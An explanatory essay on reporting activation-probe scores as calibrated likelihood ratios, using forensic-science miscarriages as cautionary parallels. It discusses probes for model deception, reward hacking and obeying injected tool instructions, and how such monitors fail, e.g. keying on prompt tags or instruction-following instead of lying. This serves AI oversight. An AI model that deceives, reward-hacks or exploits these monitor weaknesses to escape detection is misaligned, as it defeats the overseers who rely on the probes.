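# Reporting activation-probe scores as calibrated evidence for reviewers and automated policies

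## What a probe score says and what its reader needs to know

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and returns a score. Developers train probes to detect worrying behavior, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack or a model deceiving the person it works for. A high score means that the model's internal state resembles its states on examples of that behavior in the probe's training data. Before a person or software acts on the score, someone has to determine how strong this evidence is.

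Forensic scientists have had the same reporting problem for much longer. A laboratory measures how similar two voices or two glass fragments are, then has to tell a court how strong that evidence is. Forensic experts have a long record of overstating their evidence, notoriously in the FBI's microscopic hair comparisons. Most experts in forensic inference now recommend stating a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is under one hypothesis than under its alternative. This method suits probe scores rather well, because a developer can run a probe over thousands of labelled cases and count how often each score occurs under each label.

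### From activations to a score

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations from a single layer near the middle of the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

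The simplest design is the linear probe. It holds one weight for each number in the list, multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. For a passage of n tokens it averages these sums and adds a constant:

z = b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then maps z to a number between 0 and 1, so z = 0 gives 0.5 and z = 1.7 gives about 0.85. Training adjusts w and b until the positive examples (those with the property) tend to score near 1 and the negative examples near 0. The raw score is the sigmoid's output for a new passage.

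Probes are popular because they use activations the model already computes, so running them takes almost no extra compute. Kramár and colleagues got accuracy comparable to a full language model used as the classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the computing cost. More elaborate probes also need little compute. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters and a running memory of earlier tokens. It scores every token as the model runs, and it slowed the model's output by 0.6% when given a dedicated extra processor.

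There are several ways to combine a probe's token scores into one number for a whole transcript. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that averaging over all tokens works badly on long inputs, because harmless text dilutes the effect of a short dangerous passage. Their alternative keeps a moving average, in which each new token counts for half, and reports the highest value that the average reaches. For example, if five tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their plain average is 0.42, while a moving average that starts at zero peaks at 0.69. The text and the weights are the same in both cases, and only the pooling method differs. A reader who sees "0.69" on a dashboard can't tell which method produced it, and so can't attach any fixed meaning to the number.

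### Thresholds, false positives and AUROC

An operator usually acts on a score by picking a threshold and treating everything above it as an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that land above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of positive cases that do. Raising the threshold lowers both. Alfano and colleagues set theirs so that the probe would flag at most 5% of the benign traces in a validation set. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in their test data.

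A false-positive rate is the share of negative transcripts that raise an alarm. It is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, which can be very different. If 1 transcript in 2,000 is positive, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 20 false alarms for every positive transcript. Even a probe that catches every positive would then be wrong about 95% of the time when it raises an alarm.

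Researchers usually summarise a probe's quality with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC measures discrimination, or how well the scores separate positives from negatives, and depends only on the order of the scores. If scores run from 0 to 1, squaring them all changes 0.85 to 0.72 but leaves the AUROC the same, so a reader can't use AUROC to judge how likely a case that scores 0.85 is to be positive.

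A high AUROC also does not guarantee a useful alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 positive cases. Gao's protocol called for at least 40 positives, so the test was too small by its own standard, but two more cases would hardly have changed the result. This can happen if, for example, 6% of negative cases score higher than every positive case and the other 94% score lower than every positive case. The AUROC is then 0.94, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 5% is higher than all the positive scores.

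Less extreme versions are common. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 but detected 56.8% of positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates and use a version that covers only rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. This version is better for choosing between probes, but it doesn't help someone interpret a particular score.

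### Who acts on the score

Probe scores have two quite different recipients, human reviewers and automated policies. A reviewer opens a transcript with a score attached and must decide whether the transcript shows the behaviour, and then whether to close the case, pass it to a colleague or suspend an account. The reviewer can read the text, and may know something about the user or the task that the probe had no access to.

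The other user is an automated rule, which compares the score with a threshold and acts without a person reviewing the case first. It might stop an agent partway through a task, block a reply or, as in the system that Kramár and colleagues describe, send cases in the uncertain middle range to a larger language model to reassess. Because nobody exercises judgement when the rule acts, whoever sets it has to decide in advance which scores justify which actions in all future cases.

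Most monitoring needs both reviewers and automated policies, because people can't read everything. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions an investigation of security incidents at Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts. At that scale, reviewers see only the small fraction that an automated policy selects.

The reviewer and the designer of the rule both need to know how likely a case with this score is to be positive and how much harm a false positive or a false negative would do, and they can't get either from the raw score.

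### What a score between 0.8 and 0.9 is worth

Suppose a company has a probe for deception and wants to interpret a transcript's score of 0.85. It assembles a calibration set of 1,200 transcripts that were not used to train the probe. People have read and labelled them all, 200 as positive (the model deceived someone) and 1,000 as negative. The company runs the probe on the set and finds that 35 transcripts score between 0.8 and 0.9, of which 30 are positive and 5 are negative.

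The share of transcripts in this band that were deceptive depends on how many negative transcripts the company happened to label. In the calibration set, it was 30 out of 35, or 86%. If the company had labelled 10,000 negatives instead of 1,000, about 50 of them would have fallen in the band, and the share would have been 30 out of 80, or 38%, with the same probe and the same score.

The likelihood ratio (LR) is a more stable number because it treats each group separately. Of the 200 positive transcripts, 30 (15%) fall in the band, and of the 1,000 negative ones, 5 (0.5%) do. A score in this band is therefore 15 / 0.5 = 30 times as probable if the transcript is deceptive than if it isn't. Labelling ten times as many negatives of the same kind would leave the ratio at about 30.

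Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, connects this number to the one the reviewer wants. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give it in the form that forensic scientists use:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

H₁ and H₂ are two hypotheses that can't both be true, here "the transcript is deceptive" and "the transcript is not deceptive". E is the evidence, a score between 0.8 and 0.9, and the vertical bar means "given". The prior odds are the odds of deception before considering the score. They come from the base rate, which is how common deception is among the transcripts in question. The posterior odds are the odds after considering the score.

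In the calibration set, the prior odds are 200 to 1,000, or 1 to 5. Multiplying by 30 gives 6 to 1, the same 86% probability as before. If the company then runs the probe on its ordinary traffic, where 1 transcript in 2,000 is deceptive, the prior odds are 1 to 1,999. Multiplying by 30 gives 30 to 1,999, a probability of about 1.5%.

Among 400,000 ordinary transcripts, 200 are deceptive, as many as in the calibration set, and 15% of those, or 30, score between 0.8 and 0.9. Of the 399,800 honest transcripts, 0.5%, or 1,999, also score in that band. The band therefore contains 1,999 honest transcripts alongside the 30 deceptive ones, compared with 5 alongside 30 in the calibration set.

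| Where the transcript comes from | Base rate | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Chance of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced test set | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 30 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| The company's calibration set | 1 in 6 | 1 to 5 | 30 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Ordinary traffic | 1 in 2,000 | 1 to 1,999 | 30 | 1 to 67 | 1.5% |

Base rates vary about this much in practice. Goodfire studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution, instead of doing the task as intended. It occurred in between 50% and 96% of runs across three open-source models and three benchmarks. At those base rates, an LR of 30 makes reward hacking close to certain. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful requests are a negligible fraction of real traffic, although exactly half of the roughly 70,000 prompts in their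 training set were harmful.

The same arithmetic shows why the raw score should not be read as a probability. Alfano and colleagues call their probe's output a "probability score", and they gave harmful and benign chunks equal weight in training. If that training worked perfectly, a score of 0.85 would mean an 85% chance of harm if half of all chunks were harmful, but nothing in the training guarantees even that. If the company's probe was trained similarly, a true 85% at even prior odds would correspond to an LR of 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, whereas the company's own count put it at 30. The company therefore has three candidate percentages for one transcript: 85 from the probe, 86 from the calibration set and 1.5 from Bayes' rule with the right base rate. The first two are close only by coincidence, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

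The 1.5% holds only if transcripts in ordinary traffic score the way those in the calibration set did, and they may not. When Gao set thresholds to produce 10% false alarms, two of the monitors produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. If honest transcripts landed in the company's band twice as often in traffic as in calibration, the LR would fall to 15 and the chance of deception to about 0.7%.

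### The expert's part and the decision-maker's part

Forensic science uses Bayes' rule to divide the work between the expert and the court. The expert reports the likelihood ratio, because the expert has studied how often such findings occur under each hypothesis. The court sets the prior odds from everything else it has heard. The court also decides what to do, because the laboratory should not judge how serious it is to convict an innocent person compared with freeing a guilty one.

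Charles Berger, principal scientist at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, told the journalist Joost van Egmond that he had often had to disappoint lawyers who wanted the probability that the suspect did it, because of the "limits that logic imposes on statements you can make" from an observation. A finding alone doesn't determine that probability. Slides on forensic reporting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has put online quote the forensic scientist Ian Evett's version of the rule: "consider the probability of the evidence, given the proposition."

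For a probe, the team that runs it reports that a score in this band is about 30 times more probable for a deceptive transcript than for an honest one. The reviewer or the rule's designer supplies the base rate and decides how much each kind of error matters. Keeping these separate lets reviewers use what they know about a particular transcript. If it comes from an account with a history of abuse, the prior odds are much higher than 1 to 1,999, and a reviewer can't easily account for that when given a percentage that already includes the general base rate. Low base rates are also hard to measure. A random sample of 2,000 transcripts from the company's traffic would contain no deceptive ones more than a third of the time. Base rates drift as users and models change, so a percentage that includes last month's rate becomes outdated even if the probe behaves exactly as before.

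The consequences of acting on a flag matter just as much. At 1.5%, about 1 flagged transcript in 68 is deceptive. Reading 68 transcripts to find one case of deception could be worthwhile, but suspending 68 accounts to stop one offender would be unacceptable, even though the probe's score and LR are the same in both situations.

In a company, unlike in a court, the people who run the probe often also have the best data on the base rate, so they should share it with the reviewer. They can give the base rate as a separate figure, with its source, so that the reviewer can replace it.

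The likelihood-ratio framework has wide official backing. Its advocates, according to Morrison and colleagues, include the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association, the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales, the association of forensic providers in the United Kingdom and Ireland, and the forensic institute serving police in Australia and New Zealand. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes has been working to introduce it in nearly sixty laboratories, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), and the Dutch institute has used it in all its departments since 2010.

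Some people, including statisticians, disagree. In Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method*, a NIST researcher named Lund accepts that an expert can arrive at a sound LR for the expert's own use, but objects to telling jurors to adopt it as theirs. Two experts can both reason correctly and still reach substantially different LRs because they made different modelling choices. This objection is weaker against a probe than against an expert's private judgement, because anyone with the calibration set can repeat the count. It still applies, though, because someone chose which negative transcripts to include and how wide to make the band. The company's LR of 30 rests on just five honest transcripts in the band. With three it would have been 50, and with eight about 19. Reviewers should receive those counts with the LR.

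### The prosecutor's fallacy

Even a sound likelihood ratio does harm if the reader mistakes it for the posterior odds. Readers can easily take "this score is 30 times more probable if the transcript is deceptive", which is about the score, to mean "it is 30 times more probable that the transcript is deceptive", which is about the transcript. Lawyers and statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. In the company's traffic, it turns odds of about 67 to 1 against deception into odds of 30 to 1 in favour.

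A reviewer can also commit the fallacy without using ratios. The chance that this transcript is honest is 98.5%, but the reviewer might put it at 0.5% because only 0.5% of honest transcripts score in this band.

Even careful people mistake a probe's likelihood ratio for the posterior odds, and the usual way of testing probes helps to hide the error. On an evenly balanced test set, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the two numbers are equal and confusing them doesn't change any answers. In real traffic with a base rate of 1 in 2,000, treating the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds overstates the odds by a factor of 1,999.

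## What went wrong when forensic experts overstated their evidence

Experts can overstate their evidence before any reader misreads it. The best-documented examples come from criminal courts, where experts made several kinds of mistakes. Each kind has a close equivalent in probe reports.

### The FBI hair review

Before DNA testing of hair became routine around 2000, forensic examiners used a microscope to compare a hair from the crime scene with a sample of about 50 from the suspect. They compared more than 20 features and decided whether the hairs were "consistent". *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) explains that this finding was hard to interpret because hairs from one person vary, hairs from different people can look the same, and nobody knew how often a stranger's hair would also be consistent. Without that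 frequency, an examiner could say that the suspect might be the source, but couldn't work out a likelihood ratio.

Between 2009 and 2012, DNA testing cleared three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped to convict. In July 2012 the FBI, the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers agreed to review the old cases. According to The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, they first decided what the science could support and which kinds of statement went beyond it. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* reported that the FBI's examiners had never had such a standard in writing.

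The reviewers looked at cases from before 2000 in which hair evidence had pointed to the defendant, the defendant was convicted and nobody had tested the DNA. They counted a transcript as erroneous if it contained at least one erroneous statement, even if the examiner had also told the jury that hair comparison was not an exact science.

The first results came out in April 2015, in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). Examiners had given incriminating testimony in 268 trials and made erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96%. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of these defendants had been executed and five had died of other causes on death row.

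By 2018 the FBI had reviewed 484 transcripts and found errors in 450 (93%), with more than 2,000 erroneous statements in all. It had also reviewed 1,729 laboratory reports from cases without a transcript, and found errors in 856 (50%).

### Three kinds of erroneous statement

In the first kind of overstatement, the examiner said or implied that the hair came from the defendant and could not have come from anyone else. The equivalent for a probe is writing "the model was lying" because a score of 0.85 cleared a threshold. In the company's ordinary traffic, about 67 of every 68 transcripts with such a score are honest.

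The second kind was giving the match a statistical weight that no data supported, whether in numbers or in words such as "rare" or "unlikely". The Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* describes an extreme example from a state laboratory. At Gary Nelson's murder trial in Georgia, the laboratory's director testified that he could narrow the source of a hair to about 120 of the 60,000 Black residents of the county, Nelson among them. He had never examined the hair. The FBI had examined it and reported that it was unsuitable for comparison. Even if the figure had been sound, about 119 other people in the county could have been the source. Nelson spent 11 years on death row before Georgia's supreme court overturned the conviction.

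Reporting a raw probe score of 0.85 as "an 85% probability of deception" is the same mistake. So is quoting the company's likelihood ratio of 30 for a kind of transcript that the calibration set didn't contain.

The third kind was citing experience as if it were a probability. At an FBI symposium in 1985, the forensic scientist Peter DeForest objected to experts who told juries that they had examined thousands of hairs and never found two from different people that were alike. As Wisconsin Watch notes, there was no database of hairs to check this against, and no examiner can memorise every hair they have seen. A probe team makes a similar claim when it writes "we have looked at thousands of this probe's alarms and almost never seen a false one". This claim is evidence only if someone determined whether each of those alarms was correct and kept count.

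Erroneous statements were almost twice as common in testimony as in written reports. In Emerson Stevens's case, the examiner wrote in his report only that a hair "could have originated from" the victim. At trial he added that the hair had "a unique pattern" and, according to the prosecutor, that he was unlikely to come across two people whose hair he couldn't tell apart.

Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is a desire to win the trial. They also suggest that testimony has more room for mistakes because it is longer than a report, and that the transcripts and reports may come from different kinds of case. Whatever the cause, a claim that is careful in the first document can be overstated later. A probe team might report a likelihood ratio of 30, which becomes "strong evidence of deception" in the incident summary and "the model deceived a customer" in the email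 to management.

### Wrong statements and wrong convictions

The 96% figure is the share of trials in which an examiner overstated the evidence. It doesn't measure how often examiners linked a hair to the wrong person, because an examiner could exaggerate a correct match against a guilty defendant. Many of the defendants may also have faced other strong evidence. The FBI has never published the transcripts or the names of the cases, so outsiders can't check how the reviewers classified the statements.

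Hair evidence was unsafe even when examiners kept within the agreed limits. Cole and colleagues examined 99 cases in which state or local examiners had linked a hair to a defendant who was later exonerated. In 61% of them, the examiner had used wording that the FBI review would have called appropriate, such as "consistent with". They conclude that this wording was as damaging as erroneous wording.

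That conclusion goes further than their data allow. Every case in their sample ended in a wrongful conviction, so the sample can't show how often either kind of wording leads to one. They also lacked complete transcripts for most of the cases and may have missed some erroneous statements. But the cases do show that "consistent with" is a poor safeguard. The phrase covers everything from very weak to very strong evidence, so jurors have to guess how strong the evidence is. A reviewer who reads "This score is consistent with deception" would have to make the same guess.

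### Brandon Mayfield: checkers who knew the answer

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. The FBI's computer searched millions of prints and returned 20 candidates, and an examiner decided that one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed. In April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative, but the FBI said it was "absolutely confident" and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert then agreed with the FBI. That same day, when Mayfield had been in custody for two weeks, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

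Four people had reached the same wrong conclusion, and the last three knew what answer they were checking. Some of the fingerprint experts the FBI later brought in called the verification "tainted" for this reason. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated the case and reported in 2006 that it had found no compelling evidence that the verification procedure caused the error. It pointed out that the court's expert had no FBI colleagues to please and still agreed with the identification. This is a good argument against blaming pressure from colleagues, but a weaker one against blaming expectation, because the court had asked the expert to review an identification the FBI had already made.

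The Inspector General put more weight on other causes. The two men's prints were unusually similar, with as many as ten points arranged the same way. A search of millions of prints makes such a coincidence more likely, because the computer looks for the closest candidates whether or not the true source is in the database. After finding these points, the examiners began to see further features in the blurred Madrid print that were only in Mayfield's. When a whole section of the print didn't match, they attributed it to a separate touch, perhaps by someone else.

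The same errors could happen with a probe. Among 400,000 ordinary transcripts, the highest-scoring honest ones will look a lot like deception simply because there are so many transcripts. A reviewer who sees the score before reading may then interpret an ambiguous sentence as evasive. If a second reviewer sees the score and the first reviewer's verdict, a report that counts the probe and both reviewers as three independent findings overstates the evidence.

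After the case, the FBI required examiners to record what they saw in the crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's print. Whenever a conclusion rested on a single print, a second examiner had to check it without knowing the first result. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) also describes an FBI accuracy study in which several examiners independently compared the same prints. A second independent examination would have caught every false match in the study and most of the missed matches.

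### Sally Clark: multiplying dependent probabilities

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly, in 1996 and 1998. At her murder trial in 1999, the paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden unexplained deaths of infants) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The figure came from squaring 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of one cot death in an affluent, non-smoking family.

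Squaring is correct only if the two deaths are independent, meaning that a first cot death makes a second no more likely. Brothers share genes and a home, so there was no good reason to assume independence. If a first death made a second ten times as likely, for example, the figure would be 1 in 7.3 million. The Royal Statistical Society publicly objected to the calculation in 2001.

The calculation also left out the probability of the alternative explanation. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders of infants by their mother, and the jury needed to know how likely one was relative to the other. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had withheld test results, though it also criticized the statistic.

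Suppose the company runs a second deception probe on the same transcript and also gets a likelihood ratio of 30. Multiplying the two ratios gives 900, which would raise the chance of deception in ordinary traffic from 1.5% to 31%. But if both probes were trained on the same examples and read the same layer of the model, the second may add almost nothing, and the right figure could still be close to 1.5%. Combining dependent evidence requires a different rule. Reporting that "only 0.5% of honest transcripts score in this band" without saying how many deceptive ones do would repeat the other half of Meadow's mistake.

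### Adam Scott: a figure that left out contamination

In October 2011, police charged Adam Scott, a young man from Devon, with a rape in Manchester. A private laboratory had found DNA matching his on a swab from the victim. It reported that the chance of such a match was about one in a billion if the DNA came from someone unrelated to him. Scott said he had never been to Manchester, and his phone records placed him in Plymouth a few hours after the attack, but he spent months in custody. The laboratory then turned out to have reused a plastic tray that should have been thrown away. The tray had earlier held Scott's saliva from an unrelated incident, and traces of it had contaminated the test.

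The one in a billion may well have been right as the chance that a stranger's DNA would match by coincidence. It left out the chance that the laboratory would produce a match by mistake, which is almost certainly much larger. If m is the chance of a coincidental match and e is the chance of a false match through error, then to a close approximation

likelihood ratio = 1 / (m + e)

If m is 1 in a billion and e is 1 in 100,000, the likelihood ratio is about 100,000. Leaving out e overstates the ratio by a factor of 10,000. Making m even smaller barely changes the ratio, because e limits it.

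Probe systems can have errors comparable to contamination in a forensic lab. If a logging bug gives the maximum score to 1 in every 1,000 transcripts, whatever they contain, then the maximum score can't have a likelihood ratio above 1,000. A team that fits a smooth curve to its calibration scores and reads off a ratio of a million has ignored failures that the curve doesn't model.

### *R v T*: a court rejects the formula

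Courts can also react badly when an expert presents a likelihood ratio poorly. In *R v T*, a murder case that reached the Court of Appeal of England and Wales in 2010, a footwear examiner compared marks at the scene with a pair of Nike trainers from the defendant's home. He assigned a likelihood ratio of 5 to the sole pattern, 10 to the size, 2 to the wear and 1 to the damage, and multiplied them to get 100. The jury heard that there was "moderate" scientific support for the view that the trainers had made the marks, but didn't see this calculation.

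The court quashed the conviction. It reasonably objected that the examiner had kept his method out of his report, and that nobody had reliable figures for how many shoes of each kind were in use. But it also ruled that examiners should not use likelihood ratios for footwear at all. The judges treated the ratio as if it were the probability that the defendant's shoes had made the marks. The ratio is only the expert's part of Bayes' rule, and the jury supplies the prior odds.

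Dropping the formula also doesn't improve the poor data. Any opinion about the strength of a footwear match depends on how common such shoes are, even if the examiner doesn't write the figure down. Under the ruling, an examiner could say that a shoe "could have" made a mark, but had to present anything stronger as a subjective view based on experience. The phrase "could have" had accompanied many wrongful convictions on hair evidence, and appealing to experience was close to the hair examiners' third error. In 2011, about thirty forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers, including Charles Berger of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, published a statement defending the likelihood ratio.

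A probe team would repeat the examiner's mistake if it reported "moderate evidence of deception" without the counts. Deciding that the calibration set is too small for a ratio, and writing "may indicate deception" instead, would repeat the court's mistake. The team can report the ratio with the counts even when the set is small.

### What two official reviews asked for

Two American reviews tried to address these problems across forensic science. The first, the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), found that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It found no accepted statistics on how common particular hair features are. According to a summary by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, it also found that the standard method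 for comparing fingerprints didn't protect against bias and was too vague to count as scientifically validated.

The Council asked Congress to set up an independent national institute of forensic science, but Congress never did. It also recommended taking laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors, requiring accreditation, standardising the language of reports, and funding research into accuracy and examiner bias. Some restrictions on language followed. For example, the Justice Department's rules forbid forensic geologists to claim 100% certainty or a zero error rate.

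The second review, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). PCAST argued that testing is the only way to know whether a method that relies on human judgement works. Many examiners should judge many samples whose true source the researchers know, under conditions like those of casework, and experts should tell courts the resulting error rates. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison by this standard, but with a false-positive rate that could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. It rejected bite-mark analysis, and found that firearms comparison fell short because only one suitable study existed.

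The Justice Department argued that PCAST had been too strict, because it recognised only one study design as proof that a method works and dismissed other research. Ian Evett, Berger and other advocates of likelihood ratios objected to PCAST's assumption that an examiner first declares a match and then reports how often such declarations are wrong. Geoffrey Morrison and others made the same criticism in a 2017 comment, and urged laboratories to skip the match stage and report the strength of the evidence directly.

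The Justice Department's objection applies less to probes, because a developer can test a probe on thousands of labelled transcripts far more easily than a laboratory can test hundreds of examiners. A team that reports no error rates from such a test asks readers to trust it much as juries trusted the hair examiners. The second objection applies fully to probes. If a report says only that a transcript was "flagged" and that the threshold has a 1% false-positive rate, a score that barely cleared the threshold looks as incriminating as one near the maximum.

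## Stating the two hypotheses and the unit being judged

A likelihood ratio can change if either of its two hypotheses changes. The company's figure of 30 compares transcripts that its readers labelled deceptive with transcripts they labelled honest. Anyone using the figure needs to know what those labels mean and whether they apply to a single message, a conversation or a whole task.

Forensic geneticists have written rules for stating the two hypotheses. In *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics*, Gill, Hicks and colleagues ask scientists to evaluate their results under two mutually exclusive hypotheses, which they call propositions, one for each side's account of what happened. Ideally, the scientist settles the wording before seeing the results.

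### A badly posed pair and its repair

Suppose the company reports that a score between 0.8 and 0.9 is 30 times more probable if the transcript is deceptive than if it isn't. The second hypothesis, that the transcript isn't deceptive, is too vague. Gill and colleagues criticise the same wording in a statement that the evidence is a million times more probable if a suspect is the source of some blood than if he is not. The suspect might have left DNA by touching a surface with someone else's blood on it, and it is unclear whether "he is not" includes that possibility.

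A transcript can be "not deceptive" because the model answered correctly, made an honest mistake, or wrote a liar's lines in a story the user asked for. Suppose the company sorts its 1,000 honest transcripts into these three groups. 15% of the deceptive transcripts still score in the band.

| Alternative to deception | Transcripts | Scoring 0.8 to 0.9 | Share | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
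| The model answered correctly | 900 | 1 | 0.11% | 135 |
| The model made an honest mistake | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 9 |
| The model wrote lines for a character | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 2 |
| Any of these | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 30 |

The top three ratios are rough, because each rests on only one to three transcripts in the band. Even so, a reviewer who can see that the user asked for a story should use a ratio near 2, not 30. In that case, the score barely helps the reviewer decide whether the model was lying to the user or writing a character who lies.

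The overall figure also depends on how common each kind of honest transcript is:

P(E | not deceptive) = 0.90 × P(E | correct) + 0.06 × P(E | mistake) + 0.04 × P(E | character)

The weights are base rates, which the reader was supposed to supply separately from the likelihood ratio. With the same probe, the ratio would be much lower than 30 on a fiction-writing service, where far more of the honest transcripts are stories. This is one reason the negative examples have to match the cases the probe is used on.

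A better pair for the transcript with the story would be:

H₁: speaking as the assistant, the model told the user something that its own reasoning or earlier messages contradict.

H₂: the model wrote lines for a character that the user had asked for.

People can check both hypotheses against the text. The words "speaking as the assistant" keep them exclusive, because without those words a character's lie could fit both. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its ordinary assistant self, so a ratio from that paper's data would not compare these two hypotheses.

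The two hypotheses don't have to cover every possibility, but the ratio compares only those two. If an honest mistake is also plausible, the report should include a ratio for that hypothesis too. The company should choose its pairs of hypotheses before it sees the score. Otherwise, someone who wants an alarming report can pick the alternative that gives a ratio of 135.

### Resemblance, falsehood and intent

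Forensic scientists sort hypotheses into levels, which they call the hierarchy of propositions. The courtroom examples below come from the University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions*, and each has a rough counterpart in the claims people base on a deception probe.

| Level | Courtroom example | Claim about a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The glass on the defendant's clothing came from the smashed window, or from somewhere else | The text resembles the examples labelled deceptive, or those labelled honest |
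| Activity | The defendant kicked the claimant, or was not present | The model represented its statement as false, or as true |
| Offence | The defendant assaulted the claimant, or did not | The model intended to deceive the user, or did not |

A likelihood ratio calculated for one level of hypothesis can't be reused for the next level up. Gill and colleagues give the example of a woman accused of drug trafficking after officers find a package in her handbag. She says someone slipped it in. A laboratory finds DNA on the package and reports a high likelihood ratio for her being a contributor, but the package could have picked up her DNA from the inside of the bag. Finding her DNA is unsurprising whether or not she packed the drugs, so the likelihood ratio for whether she packed them could be close to 1. Gill and colleagues blame the same mistake for the wrongful charge against Adam Scott,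 which rested on a contaminated test.

The company's figure of 30 applies at the source level, because its readers sorted transcripts by what the text showed and the probe's score indicates which group a new transcript resembles. Anyone who then writes in the incident summary that the model "knew" its answer was false, or "tried to deceive" the customer, is applying the 30 one or two levels higher, where the company has no data.

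The University of Dundee's *Offense level propositions* says that offence-level questions are for the court, because they fall outside an expert witness's remit and depend on other evidence. Intent is likewise a question for the reviewer of a probe score, who can see whether the model had something to gain, repeated the falsehood when challenged or hid its actions. Gill and colleagues suggest that a laboratory reporting only on the origin of DNA should state that its report gives no information about how the DNA got there. A probe report could similarly state that the score gives no information about why the model wrote what it did.

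### What deception probes respond to

Positive and negative training examples usually differ in several ways, and a probe can separate them by any of these differences. For example, in an audit posted on LessWrong, a probe trained to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored reached an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting the prompt tag that marked the user as a free-tier customer cut the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length cut it only to 0.88.

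The author concluded that the probe was detecting the tag and not a belief. That may be right, but the model could also use the tag to infer that someone was monitoring it, so a perfect belief probe would have fallen to 0.50 too. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. A report based on this probe could state that the score separates prompts with the tag from prompts without it, but it could not make any claim about belief.

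von Klinski and colleagues designed tests that do better. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and kept 8,916 responses. They then applied eight linear probes from earlier work. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of these separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed just by detecting those instructions. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character's instructions, one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33. At 0.33, the true answer looks like the lie about two times in three.

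This seems to be partly because the probes respond to disobedience. In a separate test, the model had to do a simple sum and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes tended to score the correct answer as more deceptive, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The remaining probe did well on this test, but on a different one it ranked every true answer below every false one.

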